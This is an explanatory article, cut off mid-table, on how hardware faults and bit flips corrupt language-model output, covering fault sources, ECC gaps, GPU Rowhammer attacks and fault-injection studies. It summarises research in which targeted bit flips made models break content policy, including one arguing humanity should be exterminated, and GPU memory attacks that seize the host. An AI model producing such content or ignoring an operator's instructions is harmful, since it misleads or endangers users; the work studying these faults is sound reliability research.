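# Factual errors, collapse and harmful content in language models with hardware faults

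## How does a hardware fault reach the text a language model writes?

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. A hardware fault sometimes changes one of these numbers by turning a binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which engineers call a bit flip. The program often keeps running. Its text may then be unchanged, fluent but wrong, unreadable, or in breach of the developers' content policy. A wrong result that comes without any warning is called silent data corruption.

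A hardware fault is hard to notice because language models also make many mistakes on healthy chips, and a wrong answer caused by a fault looks like any other.

### Generating text one token at a time

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and every request then uses the same ones. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks the next token, either by taking the one with the highest score or by drawing one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn.

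A flipped bit changes the text only if it shifts the model's token scores enough to change which token is picked. Many flips do not, because the error disappears in rounding or the top token still scores highest. Researchers call such a flip a masked fault. If a different token is picked, the model continues from that token, and the rest of the answer may change too.

*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of computing errors in language models, describes two stages of text generation, prefill and decode. Prefill processes the whole prompt and leads to the first new token. Decode then produces the remaining tokens, one per pass through the model's layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from earlier tokens, using two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. The software keeps these lists in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing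 them at every step. Each decode step reads the cache and adds an entry to it.

How long a fault affects the output depends on where it occurs. When a model writes a 300-token answer, a weight with a flipped bit enters the calculation during prefill and again in each of the 299 decode passes. It then affects later users' requests too, until somebody reloads the weights or the hardware repairs the bit. Some models send each token through only part of their weights, so a faulty weight in that part of the model is used only when a token is routed through it. A flipped bit in the key-value cache affects later tokens in the same conversation and in any other conversation that shares the stored entry. A faulty activation is gone after one use, but its effect can last if it has already caused the software to store a wrong key or value in the cache or pick a wrong token.

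### How the hardware stores a number

Most models keep their weights in 16 bits or fewer. FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit floating-point formats, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits give the power of two, and so the rough size of the number. The remaining bits, the mantissa, fill in the digits. If s, e and m stand for the three fields read as whole numbers, an ordinary FP16 value is

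(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

and an ordinary BF16 value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128).

BF16 has three more exponent bits than FP16 and three fewer mantissa bits, so it covers a much wider range of values but with less precision. In both formats, an exponent of all ones represents either infinity or "not a number" (NaN), which marks an undefined result such as zero divided by zero.

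INT8 instead uses eight bits to store a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale to recover an approximate weight. A group of weights usually shares one scale.

| Format | Bits | Layout | Largest ordinary magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 mantissa | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 mantissa | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| INT8 | 8 | one whole number, times a shared scale | 128 × scale |

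A model described as INT8 usually uses other number formats too. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, the inputs to each matrix multiplication were 8-bit integers, the results were 32-bit integers, and the remaining functions ran in floating point. The quantization scales are also stored, commonly in floating point. A fault can affect any of these numbers, and how much it changes a value depends on the format and on which bit it hits.

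### Where the faults come from

Cosmic rays and other radiation can disturb the charge that represents a bit. These faults, called soft errors, do no lasting damage to the chip, and the next correct write to that location fixes the bit. Soft errors were the traditional concern. Meta put their historical rate at one fault per million devices in a July 2025 engineering post.

Faulty chips are a growing concern, and the blog Computer Architecture Today lists three origins: manufacturing defects that testing missed, defects that develop with age, and differences in timing between chips. A circuit has to settle on its answer before the next clock tick, and if it is too slow, the chip captures a wrong bit. Lower voltage makes circuits slower, so an operator who cuts the voltage to save energy also reduces the safety margin. In Xie and colleagues' model of a 14-nanometre chip design, the rate of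 wrong bits rose as the voltage fell. The small language model OPT-1.3B tolerated the lowest error rates but deteriorated badly at higher ones.

The last source of faults is deliberate attack. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip to flip bits in the rows beside it.

Whatever their cause, faults can occur in memory or in computation, and they can be random or targeted. A memory fault flips a bit in stored data, such as a weight, and affects every computation that reads the data until something corrects it. A computation fault flips a bit in an intermediate result and happens once, although a defective arithmetic unit can produce one after another. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, a random fault in the weights can hit any of 112 billion bits, while an attacker who can choose the position will look for the few that do the most harm. The literature on language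 models includes many studies of both random and targeted faults, but results for targeted faults can't be used to estimate the effect of a stray particle or an ageing chip.

Defective chips also do more than flip single bits. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a production-class data-center GPU (the kind of processor that runs most large models) down to its individual logic gates. They fixed one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1, ran 63 small test programs, and compared the resulting memory contents with those of a fault-free run. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and about 28,000 hung or raised an error. Of roughly 600 million corrupted values, 50.68% had become zero and 48.31% were wrong but valid numbers. Only 1.01% were infinities or NaNs, the values that software checks most often look for.

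Among the wrong but valid numbers, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value in just one bit. Earlier reports on ordinary processors (CPUs) had put that share at 72 to 98%. The flips also fell more often in the mantissa than in the exponent. Xie and colleagues assumed the opposite for timing errors and injected them into the higher bits, reasoning that late signals tend to corrupt those. Both may be right, since a permanently stuck signal and a late one are different defects, so an experiment that flips one random bit in one weight doesn't closely model either. The simulation covered only a cut-down GPU running arithmetic exercises, not a language model.

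### What error correction catches

The standard defence against memory faults is an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds a few check bits to each block of data. The hardware uses them on every read to test whether the block has changed. The usual kind of ECC corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that Nvidia's workstation cards use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The hardware repairs a single flip while the program keeps running. Two flips raise an error, and on that generation of cards the GPU aborts all running work and needs a reset. Three or more flips can produce the same check result as a different, repairable error, and the hardware then "corrects" the block to another wrong value, causing silent data corruption.

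ECC has a second gap, which is probably the larger one for language models. It checks whether data come out of memory as they went in, not whether they were correct to begin with. If a faulty arithmetic unit miscalculates an activation, the memory stores the wrong number with valid check bits. The same could happen to a weight if the software converts it to another format on a defective chip while loading the model. Tung and colleagues gave their simulated GPU ECC on its caches and memory, and silent corruption still came through the unprotected logic. They estimate that protecting arithmetic as thoroughly would take twice the hardware to detect errors by duplication, and three times the hardware to correct them.

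Until 2026, ECC had protected GPUs against Rowhammer. Earlier attacks produced between 16 and 758 bit flips per gigabyte, almost all of them isolated enough for ECC to correct, and Nvidia recommended switching ECC on. Lin and colleagues produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with ECC off. At that density, some blocks had more than one flip. The four cards together had 387 double flips, which ECC would detect but could not correct, and 2 triple flips, which it would miss.

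Lin and colleagues then repeated the attack with ECC enabled, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in cloud machines whose provider did not offer the setting. They counted 94 uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, and one silent miscorrection, and showed that an attacker could use either kind of error to take control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) mistakenly reports that the attack succeeded on all four cards with ECC enabled.

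The 94 to 1 ratio matters to anyone running a language model on such a card because, even under deliberate attack, ECC mostly turned corruption into a crash, which produces no wrong text. However, Lin and colleagues found that a program could keep using the corrupted data for about ten milliseconds before the GPU stopped it.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond workstation cards. Lin and colleagues caused no bit flips in the cards they tested with GDDR6X, newer GDDR6 or HBM, the stacked memory that data-center GPUs use. They warn that server cards use the same grade of error-correcting code, so a triple flip would get past it there too if someone caused one. Nvidia advised keeping ECC on, adding isolation between the GPU and the host's memory, and watching the error counters. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, passed this advice on to its members in August. According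 to the guidance, ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself", and a driver update alone will not fix the problem.

Corrupted weights in memory are thus a realistic risk on a machine without ECC, or on one that shares a vulnerable card with an attacker. In a well-run data center with ECC on, ECC should repair a stray single-bit flip before it affects any text, and the remaining silent errors should come mainly from arithmetic, which is consistent with the field evidence.

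### How often it happens

The most detailed record comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs with confirmed defects from clusters that train language models. Their diagnosis system has handled 40 incidents of silent corruption. The researchers rule out the machines' memory, which had error correction (ECC), as the source. Ten of the 23 GPUs failed offline tests that used production workloads. The other 13 were found during live training, through crashes or unexplained jumps in the training loss (the running measure of a model's error).

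These GPUs failed inconsistently. When the engineers replayed the exact workload that had triggered the alarm, some devices produced errors every time and others in only 10^−6% of replays. A device could pass a general test and then fail on particular data, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective ones. In one case the team started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, then spiked again in later runs at different steps, whereas a software bug would normally cause spikes at the same step each time.

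Only a quarter of the ByteDance defects showed up in testing before deployment. Another quarter appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% at around one year. By contrast, Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* reports that about 80% of silent corruptions are believed to come from defects that were present from the start and escaped the factory's tests. The two accounts can overlap, since a factory defect may cause no errors for a year until particular data trigger it. Zheng and colleagues favour ageing as the explanation, because the error rate of an affected GPU typically rose over time, which a fixed flaw would not explain, and the vendor's analysis pointed to electrical resistance drifting under heavy use.

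The best public figure for how often silent corruptions occur comes from the training of Llama 3, Meta's language model. Meta counted six in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, a figure repeated in the technical notes *silent data corruption*. That is one event per 144,000 GPU-days, or roughly one every 390 years for a single GPU. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have one every day and a half. Google has reported an event every week or two while training its Gemini models, but hasn't explained how it detects them or whether its method catches the small ones.

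Meta's 2025 post reports silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, a thousand times its historical figure for soft errors. Meta, Google and Alibaba have disclosed a similar proportion for CPUs, according to Computer Architecture Today. Meta gives no time period for its figure, so it can't be converted into events per day. But it suggests that the risk behind the Llama average is probably concentrated in a handful of bad devices that fail repeatedly, rather than spread evenly over 16,000 GPUs that each fail once in four centuries.

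All the GPU and Gemini event counts above come from training. A fault during training can do lasting harm because the saved model may keep the altered weights and carry them onto healthy hardware. Zheng and colleagues saw corrupted checkpoints of this kind. No operator appears to have published a rate of silent corruption for inference, when people use the model, or the share of wrong answers that hardware causes. In the abstract of an undated @Scale talk, *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*, NVIDIA engineers call the effect of these errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood".

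The training figures are a weak substitute for figures from inference. Engineers watch a training run's loss curve around the clock and investigate sudden jumps, but a chat service has no such curve for an individual answer. The same defective GPU could therefore go unsuspected for much longer in an inference fleet, and Meta notes that corruption at that stage can reach thousands of users.

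## What kinds of wrong output have researchers distinguished?

Without field data from live services, the evidence on what a faulty model writes comes mostly from fault injection. In these experiments, researchers deliberately flip bits and compare the output with that of a baseline run with the same prompt and settings but no fault. Different groups define failure differently.

Researchers repeatedly describe three kinds of failure, under various names. A fluent error is readable, well-formed text that is wrong where the fault-free baseline run was right. Collapse means that the model repeats symbols or writes incoherent text instead of usable language on most or all prompts. Harmful content is coherent text that breaks the content policy the model was meant to follow. An evaluator needs the baseline answer to identify a fluent error, and answers to other prompts to identify collapse. Harmful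 content can be identified by checking the answer against the policy, but it can be attributed to the fault only if the baseline run complied.

### Changed answers, wrong answers and crashes

The coarsest classification comes from research on hardware reliability and ignores the meaning of the output. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six small language models on an Nvidia A100 GPU and flipped bits in its registers, which hold the numbers an instruction is working on. They classified a run as masked if every token matched the baseline run, as a silent data corruption if any token differed and the system gave no warning, and as a detected unrecoverable error if the program crashed or had to stop.

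Averaged over the six models, 21.7% of runs with one flipped bit ended in a silent corruption or a crash, compared with 85.6% of runs with eight flipped bits. Crashes made up most of the increase. The share of silent corruptions grew much more slowly and sometimes levelled off. Chai and colleagues suggest this may be because a crash ends a run before it can produce wrong text. Hardware can therefore be very unreliable and still have a low rate of silent corruption.

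The number of runs that crash also depends on which values the experimenters corrupt. Registers hold memory addresses as well as the model's data, and more than 90% of the crashes came from invalid addresses, registers or operands. The GPU only multiplies with weights and doesn't use them as addresses, so a flipped bit in a weight should crash the program much less often.

The rule that any changed token is a corruption has a weakness, because a changed answer can be just as good. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) studied single bit flips in the part of the key-value cache that stores an operator's standing instructions and that many requests share. In one example, the model suggested labelling an atom "Hydrogen" or "Helium" without the flip and "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" with it, and both answers were acceptable.

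In a follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured how often such changes made a correct answer wrong. They flipped one bit at a time in 30 randomly chosen cached values of the language model Qwen3-8B, and counted only prompts that the model had answered correctly in the baseline run. Flipping the highest mantissa bit changed 13% of the answers to Python programming problems but made only 0.29% wrong. On short trivia questions, 0.53% of the answers changed and 0.31% became wrong.

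The programming answers were about 25 times as vulnerable as the trivia answers when measured by changed tokens, but about equally vulnerable when measured by errors. The programming error figure is based on errors in only four problems. The trivia error figure is probably slightly too high, because the automatic scoring rejected some acceptable answers, such as "Tamar River" for "Tamar". After reading the answers, Yamamoto and Matsuura lowered their estimate of the share of trivia changes that were harmful from 59% to 47%.

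Tokens can also change on healthy hardware. When the same requests ran in different batches, 11% of the programming answers changed, but none became wrong. An operator who treated every changed token as corruption would get frequent false alarms.

Other researchers use the term silent data corruption only for wrong answers. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) call a fault in a maths or multiple-choice task masked if the final answer matches the reference solution, and a silent data corruption if it doesn't. If a faulty run reaches the right number but words its working differently from the fault-free run, Chai and colleagues would label the result a silent data corruption, while Sun and colleagues would label the fault masked. The labels would be swapped if both runs gave the same wrong number in the same words. Sun and colleagues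 account for the fault-free model's own mistakes in their overall results by dividing each score by that model's score, but this doesn't correct the labels on individual answers.

Chai and colleagues also change their standard within the paper. To compare tasks scored by accuracy, they take questions that the healthy model reliably answers correctly and count how often the answers stay correct. So silent data corruption rates from different studies, or even from different parts of one study, can measure different things.

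### Distorted and subtly wrong answers

Sun and colleagues found two types of output among their silent corruptions: distorted outputs, which consist of repeated or meaningless tokens, and subtly wrong outputs, which are readable but contain incorrect information. In one example, a model was solving a maths problem in steps when a plus sign turned into a minus sign in the second step. The model carried the mistake through to the last step and gave a wrong final answer.

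They measured how often each type occurred in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For memory faults, they flipped two bits in one weight, because error correction would repair a single flip. For computation faults, they flipped one or two bits in an intermediate result while the model generated a single token.

Memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, compared with 0.89 to 1.21% for computation faults. Sun and colleagues show the subtly wrong outputs in a chart but give no percentage for them in the text. Those outputs made up the majority of silent corruptions in every case except Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults, where distorted text was more common.

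The percentages for distorted text don't apply equally to both models. In a note to another chart, Sun and colleagues give a rate of less than 0.1% for Falcon3-7B's distorted outputs under computation faults. The range of 0.89 to 1.21% must therefore be either an average or the result for Qwen2.5-7B alone, and it is unclear which of these the 13.28% is too.

Subtly wrong outputs correspond only roughly to fluent errors, because Sun and colleagues compare the answer with the reference solution, not with the baseline run. Their definition allows the count to include problems that the model also gets wrong without a fault. If it does include them, some of the subtly wrong majority are ordinary mistakes. Distorted outputs correspond to collapse only if the same fault also ruins the outputs for most other prompts.

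Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, divide corrupted answers more finely:

- Token corruption is nonsense, such as repeated or malformed tokens.
- Language drift is grammatical text that mixes languages, for instance English and Chinese.
- Logical corruption is coherent text with contradictions, incorrect derivations or loops.
- Premature termination means that the model stops before it has finished its reasoning.

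The researchers call all four kinds of wrong output hallucinations, a word that more often refers to fluent falsehoods. They flipped random bits throughout each model's weights, at rates from one bit in a trillion to one in ten thousand, and tested the models on competition mathematics and programming.

The mix of failures changed as the fault rate rose. In mathematics, logical corruption was most common at low rates, language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption was most common at high rates. In programming, logical corruption was most common up to a rate of 10^−9, and above that every corrupted answer was a case of token corruption. Fluent errors and collapse could therefore be milder and more severe stages of the same damage.

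The low end of that scale is weak evidence, however. In a 16-bit model with 7 billion weights, a rate of 10^−9 means about 112 flips at once, while a rate of 10^−12 means about one flip in every nine trials. Wen and colleagues ran ten trials per setting, so any corrupted answers they counted at the lowest rate would come mostly from undamaged models. They define logical corruption only by flaws in the text, without comparing it to the baseline run, so an ordinary reasoning mistake would fit the definition.

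### One fault and many answers

All of these schemes label a run or an answer. Yamamoto and Matsuura instead label the flip, according to what it does to a whole batch of requests that read the same corrupted value. Their scheme uses two quantities. The first, τ, is the fraction of answers that change. The other, ρ, is the average overlap between the new answers and the baseline answers on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. The classes are:

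- no effect: τ = 0
- partial divergence: 0 < τ < 1
- complete divergence: τ = 1 and ρ ≥ 0.1
- collapse: τ = 1 and ρ < 0.1

If a flip changes 3 answers in a batch of 32, τ is about 0.09 and the flip counts as partial divergence. Partial divergence was the most common result in the original study's 2,400 trials. In the follow-up, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped either the highest mantissa bit or the sign bit, and all of these flips caused partial divergence. They also flipped the highest exponent bit at three positions, and two of those flips made the answers collapse.

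Partial divergence includes both a flip that turns 31 of 32 answers into gibberish and one that replaces a single word in one answer. The classification also depends on batch size. If a flip changes each answer with a probability of one half, it will change both answers in a batch of two about a quarter of the time, but it will almost never change every answer in a batch of 32. The same flip could therefore count as complete divergence in a small test and partial divergence in a large one. None of the four classes depends on whether the answers are correct, so even in complete divergence all the answers can be good.

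Still, labelling the flip separately from the answer avoids confusion, because the same flip can affect different prompts very differently. The 30 mantissa flips that changed 0.53% of the trivia answers changed 64% of the answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions.

The difference between counting flips and counting answers was largest in a test of content policy. The operator's instructions told the model to decline requests for medical advice, and Yamamoto and Matsuura sent it 89 such requests under each of the 30 flips. With 11 of the flips (37%), the model declined a request but then made a medical claim anyway, for example by linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. Only 12 of the 2,670 answers (0.45%) contained such a breach, all in response to the same two requests. Reporting only the share of flips would make the danger to an individual user look about 80 times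 larger than it was.

### The schemes side by side

In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) sort failures by meaning. They call artificial intelligence "flawed" when it makes factual errors, "weak" when its reasoning degrades and "bad" when it produces harmful content.

| Study | What it classifies | Compared with | Classes | Unreadable text counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
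| Chai and colleagues | one run | tokens of the baseline run | masked; silent data corruption; crash | silent data corruption |
| Sun and colleagues | one answer | reference solution | masked; subtly wrong; distorted | distorted |
| Wen and colleagues | one corrupted answer | nothing fixed; flaws in the text itself | logical corruption; language drift; premature termination; token corruption | token corruption |
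| Yamamoto and Matsuura | one flip, over a batch of requests | text of the baseline answers | no effect; partial divergence; complete divergence; collapse | collapse, if every answer changed |
| Yan and colleagues | one output | verdict of AI judges | flawed; weak; bad | weak |

Only Yan and colleagues have a class for harmful content, but theirs is also the only scheme aimed at the meaning of the text that has no separate class for collapse. The example outputs in their appendix show that collapsed text goes in the "weak" group, alongside answers that merely reason badly. This group includes models that don't respond, get stuck, produce output that breaks down or seem to have lost knowledge. One "weak" example is a blank answer to a question about quantum mechanics. In another, the model was asked to name three oceans and listed the same names again and again.

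### How far the "flawed", "weak" and "bad" results hold up

Yan and colleagues tested Qwen and DeepSeek models with five chosen bits for each category and 15 random bits as a control. In the "flawed" group, 85.6% of samples contained factual or logical errors. In the "weak" group, 78.3% showed degraded knowledge or reasoning, and in the "bad" group, 91.2% contained harmful content. They also reported the proportion of each type by the part of the model file that contained the flip:

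| Part of the file | Flawed | Weak | Bad | Accuracy on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (turn tokens into numbers) | 0.715 | 0.423 | 0.352 | 0.381 |
| Attention | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.824 | 0.293 |
| Feedforward layers (process each token separately) | 0.324 | 0.683 | 0.287 | 0.183 |
| Output layer (scores the next token) | 0.628 | 0.537 | 0.589 | 0.243 |
| Header and metadata (describe the file) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

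There are several reasons to doubt that different parts of a model are responsible for different kinds of failure, even though these results at first seem to link factual errors to the embeddings, reasoning errors to the feedforward layers and safety failures to attention.

The main limitation is that Yan and colleagues chose the bits using a separate score for each category, so the bits were not a neutral sample. The score for "bad" bits included how often a flip had already produced malicious behaviour on a set of trigger prompts, and the score for "weak" bits included the loss of accuracy. The 91.2% figure is therefore largely a check that the selection worked, and it can't be used to estimate how likely a fault is to produce harmful content. The groups also overlapped from the start, because a bit could enter any of the three only if it had produced at least one output that a classifier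 labelled malicious.

The score for "flawed" bits has a different problem, because it measures uncertainty rather than factual accuracy. It uses the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. A model can assign high probability to a false statement, or split its probability between two correct wordings.

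The most serious problem is with the "bad" group, whose average accuracy fell to 0.052, against 0.573 for the random flips. Yan and colleagues call this "comprehensive collapse". A model that fails 95% of its test tasks is very different from one that has lost only its safety training. The selection score was also supposed to favour flips that went unnoticed on normal inputs, but an accuracy of 5% would be hard to miss. The models may have written coherent harmful text despite losing nearly all their other abilities, or the judges may have counted some broken text as harmful. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The judges were three AI agents that debated their disagreements, and Yan and colleagues don't report how often the agents agreed.

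The numbers by region are also hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues write that flips in the output layer are the most likely to produce "weak" intelligence, with a proportion of 0.683, but their table gives that figure for the feedforward layers and 0.537 for the output layer. They also say that the output layer suffers the most severe damage overall. This is true of perplexity and the two text-overlap scores, but accuracy is lowest for the feedforward layers.

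The three proportions in each row also add up to more than 1 for every working region, and to 1.754 for the output layer. Either one output can belong to several categories, or each column comes from a different set of samples. In both cases, the figures don't show how the failures in a region are divided among the categories.

It is also unclear how many bits each test flipped. The paper's central claim is that a single flipped bit is enough, but Yan and colleagues write that each group in this experiment underwent "500-bit flip units", without explaining the term. Five bits tested on 100 prompts would make 500 single-bit tests, which would fit the claim, but this is a guess. In another experiment, on model size, they flipped between 50 and 10,000 bits.

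The example outputs support some of the categories better than others. The clearest example is a fluent error in response to a question about who wrote the Harry Potter books. The model named J.K. Rowling before the bit flip, but afterwards it named a writer called Catharina Evelyn Harry and gave dates for her birth and death.

The other "flawed" examples are less convincing. One is a puzzle about three people's heights, which tests reasoning, but poor reasoning defines the "weak" category. The answer after the flip still has the three people in the right order, but it repeats one name and doesn't indicate who is taller. In another example, about winter clothing, the answer before the flip already recommends lightweight garments and describes coats as summer clothing, so it is a poor baseline for comparison.

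In the main example of "bad" intelligence, the prompt in the appendix asks the model to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated. The abstract, however, says that a flipped bit caused the model to answer ordinary user queries by declaring that humans should be exterminated. Before the flip, the model gave a confused discussion of the word "extinction", without clearly refusing. After the flip, it argued the case as requested. The change is real and undesirable, but complying with a harmful request is less alarming than making the threat unprompted. The same answer says that humans are Earth's earliest form of life, so it would qualify as "flawed" as well as "bad".

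Bit flips chosen for their effect did far more damage than random ones, and some of the resulting text was readable but wrong or harmful. The percentages don't show that these are separate failures, or that each comes from a particular part of the model.

### Outcomes that fit none of the three

Some faults leave no answer to classify. In Yan and colleagues' table, a flip in the header or metadata of the model file left the model inoperative, with zeros in every category. If researchers classify only the model's text, they will count no errors in this case. Crashes cause the same problem, so Chai and colleagues count them separately. A blank answer looks much like a crash to a user, although the program is still running and may report success.

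Other answers start correctly but don't end. *BitHydra* (2025), a study of bit flips that make a model generate more text, gives an example in which the prompt asked for the capital of France. The model correctly answered Paris, praised the city in good English, and then repeated itself endlessly. A program that searches for the word "Paris" would mark this answer correct. Wen and colleagues would probably call it logical corruption, since their definition includes loops, while Yan and colleagues classify a similar loop as "weak". At least in its first paragraph, the answer is neither a fluent error nor unusable language, but it occupies the hardware for as long as the operator lets it run.

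An error rate can also include failures of format. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's MMLU-Pro test, the model had to end its answer with a marker, and an answer without one counted as incorrect. Of the 659 answers that went from correct to incorrect under the mantissa flips, 303 lacked the marker. A simple format check would therefore catch nearly half of these errors, and the answers it caught might include sound reasoning that the model did not finish.

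A switch of language is also hard to classify. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single flips into three models on 13 tasks. They noticed that one model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek, sometimes changed from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training data. They don't say how often this happened, and their results otherwise consist of accuracy scores. An answer in Chinese may be entirely correct, though useless to somebody who reads only English. Whether it is scored as wrong depends on the script that extracts the answer, which may accept it if the script searches for a number but not if it searches for an English phrase.

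Nearly all of these outcomes also occur on healthy hardware because of software bugs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined 102 bugs that caused unexpected output in the programs that run language models. In 36% of them the output was full of garbled characters, and in 20% it was meaningless. Another 17% made the output differ between software set-ups even with all randomness turned off. In 15% the output was far too short or too long, and sometimes never stopped. The remaining 13 bugs caused excessive repetition.

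Software faults can also cause fluent errors. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 silent faults in two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and includes a category for text that looks valid while the model's benchmark scores fall. About 19% of the faults came from limited numerical precision rather than a mistake in the program's logic. In these cases, small rounding differences changed the output even though the hardware was working as designed.

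## How do experiments inject faults, and how many trials do they need?

Software bugs and ordinary mistakes can produce the same bad output as a hardware fault, so a fault-injection experiment has to make the flipped bit the only difference between two runs.

### One trial from start to finish

The experimenter first chooses a fault model, which specifies how many bits flip, in what kind of data and for how long. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits per weight because ECC would correct a single flip. But ECC normally stops the program when it detects a double flip, so two-bit faults affect the output mainly on machines without ECC, where single flips would affect it too. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit at a time, since not every GPU or on-chip memory has full ECC.

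Both groups injected faults at random positions inside the model's transformer blocks, the repeated units of attention and feedforward layers. They left out the output layer, which Chai and colleagues found to be the most sensitive component in all six of their models. In one of these models, more than 18% of the faults that disturbed the output layer's result led to a wrong output, compared with roughly 3 to 6% for attention and feedforward layers.

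Results also depend on how an experiment chooses where to inject a fault. In the language model Phi-3.5-mini, a normalization layer (which rescales activations) has 3,072 weights, while the largest feedforward matrix has about 50 million. If an experimenter picks a layer at random and then a weight within it, the two are hit equally often, whereas a stray particle would hit the matrix about 16,000 times as often as the normalization layer. Huang and colleagues chose a location within a part of a random block, but don't say whether they weighted the parts by size.

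Experiments can flip a random bit or a fixed one, and Huang and colleagues tried both. They tested Phi-3.5-mini on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, injecting faults into activations during prefill. Flipping the highest exponent bit cut accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%, a loss of 21.2 percentage points. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits that bit one time in sixteen, which would lower average accuracy by 21.2/16, or about 1.3 points. The measured loss with random bits was 1.29 points, so nearly all of it could come from the few flips that hit this bit, with the many others doing little harm.

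Experimenters also choose when to inject a fault. Huang and colleagues separated the calculation of the first token from the rest of prefill. Averaged over three models, activation faults lowered BoolQ accuracy by 4.2 points at the first token and 0.9 points in the rest of prefill. Faults in later decode steps had no effect, because the first token already contained the answer. A corrupted weight in a running service was often corrupted before the request arrived, so experiments imitate this most closely by injecting the weight fault before prefill, as Sun and colleagues did.

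Then the experimenter records the baseline run. Both groups used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. Many services sample tokens at random instead, so measuring a fault's effect in those services requires comparing many answers with and without the bit flip.

Even with greedy decoding, the other requests in a batch can change the text a model generates. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that a different batch alone made 1.5% of MMLU-Pro answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a mantissa flip. As a control, they ran their whole procedure without a flip, and the outputs before and after were identical in every run.

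The baseline also needs to go through any format conversion applied to the faulty model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) rounded a group of weights to INT8, flipped a bit and converted the result back to BF16. It did the same for the baseline without the flip, so that rounding errors wouldn't be counted as fault damage.

The software flips a bit by applying an operation called exclusive-or to the stored number and a mask that has a 1 only at the chosen position. In BF16, the weight 0.5 has the bits 0 01111110 0000000. Flipping the highest mantissa bit gives 0 01111110 1000000, which is 0.75. For activations, a short function called a hook flips the bit whenever the model reaches the chosen layer.

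The model generates its answer, and the experimenter compares it with the baseline answer or the reference solution. The experimenter then applies the same mask again, which restores the weight exactly. Without this step, faults would accumulate, and the hundredth trial would run with a hundred of them. If the server reuses its key-value cache, the experimenter also has to clear the cache, because entries calculated with the faulty weight would remain after the weight is restored.

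### Injecting into weights, activations or instructions

Injecting faults by changing weights and activations in software is fast. Sun and colleagues ran over 13 million injections in about 4,800 GPU-hours, or roughly 1.3 GPU-seconds each. But this method changes only those values, not memory addresses, so it misses most crashes.

Chai and colleagues injected faults at a lower level, using NVBitFI, a tool that alters GPU instructions as they run. The tool first records which instructions the program executes in a normal run. In each trial, it picks one of those instructions and flips a bit in a register that the instruction reads. Of 200 silent corruptions they traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. In one example, the GPU calculated the right value but wrote it to the wrong place in memory, an error that flipping a bit in a weight can't reproduce.

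Instruction-level injection imitates a brief error in a register, not a lasting one in a weight. It also can't directly reach circuits that no instruction refers to, such as those that schedule work on the GPU. Hardware simulations can include these circuits, but Chai and colleagues consider such simulations too slow for language models. They tested models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, using 500 to 5,000 runs per setting.

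Flipping a weight directly imitates a corrupted weight more closely than instruction-level injection does. Injecting faults at the instruction level is better suited to errors that arise during calculation, especially if the experimenter wants to know how often the program will crash.

### Two large studies

Sun and colleagues reported an average performance loss of 2.28% and a maximum of 13.09%. Huang and colleagues built an injection tool, LLMFI, and found losses of up to 4.25% on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01% on generative tasks, in which the model writes out a solution.

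| | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
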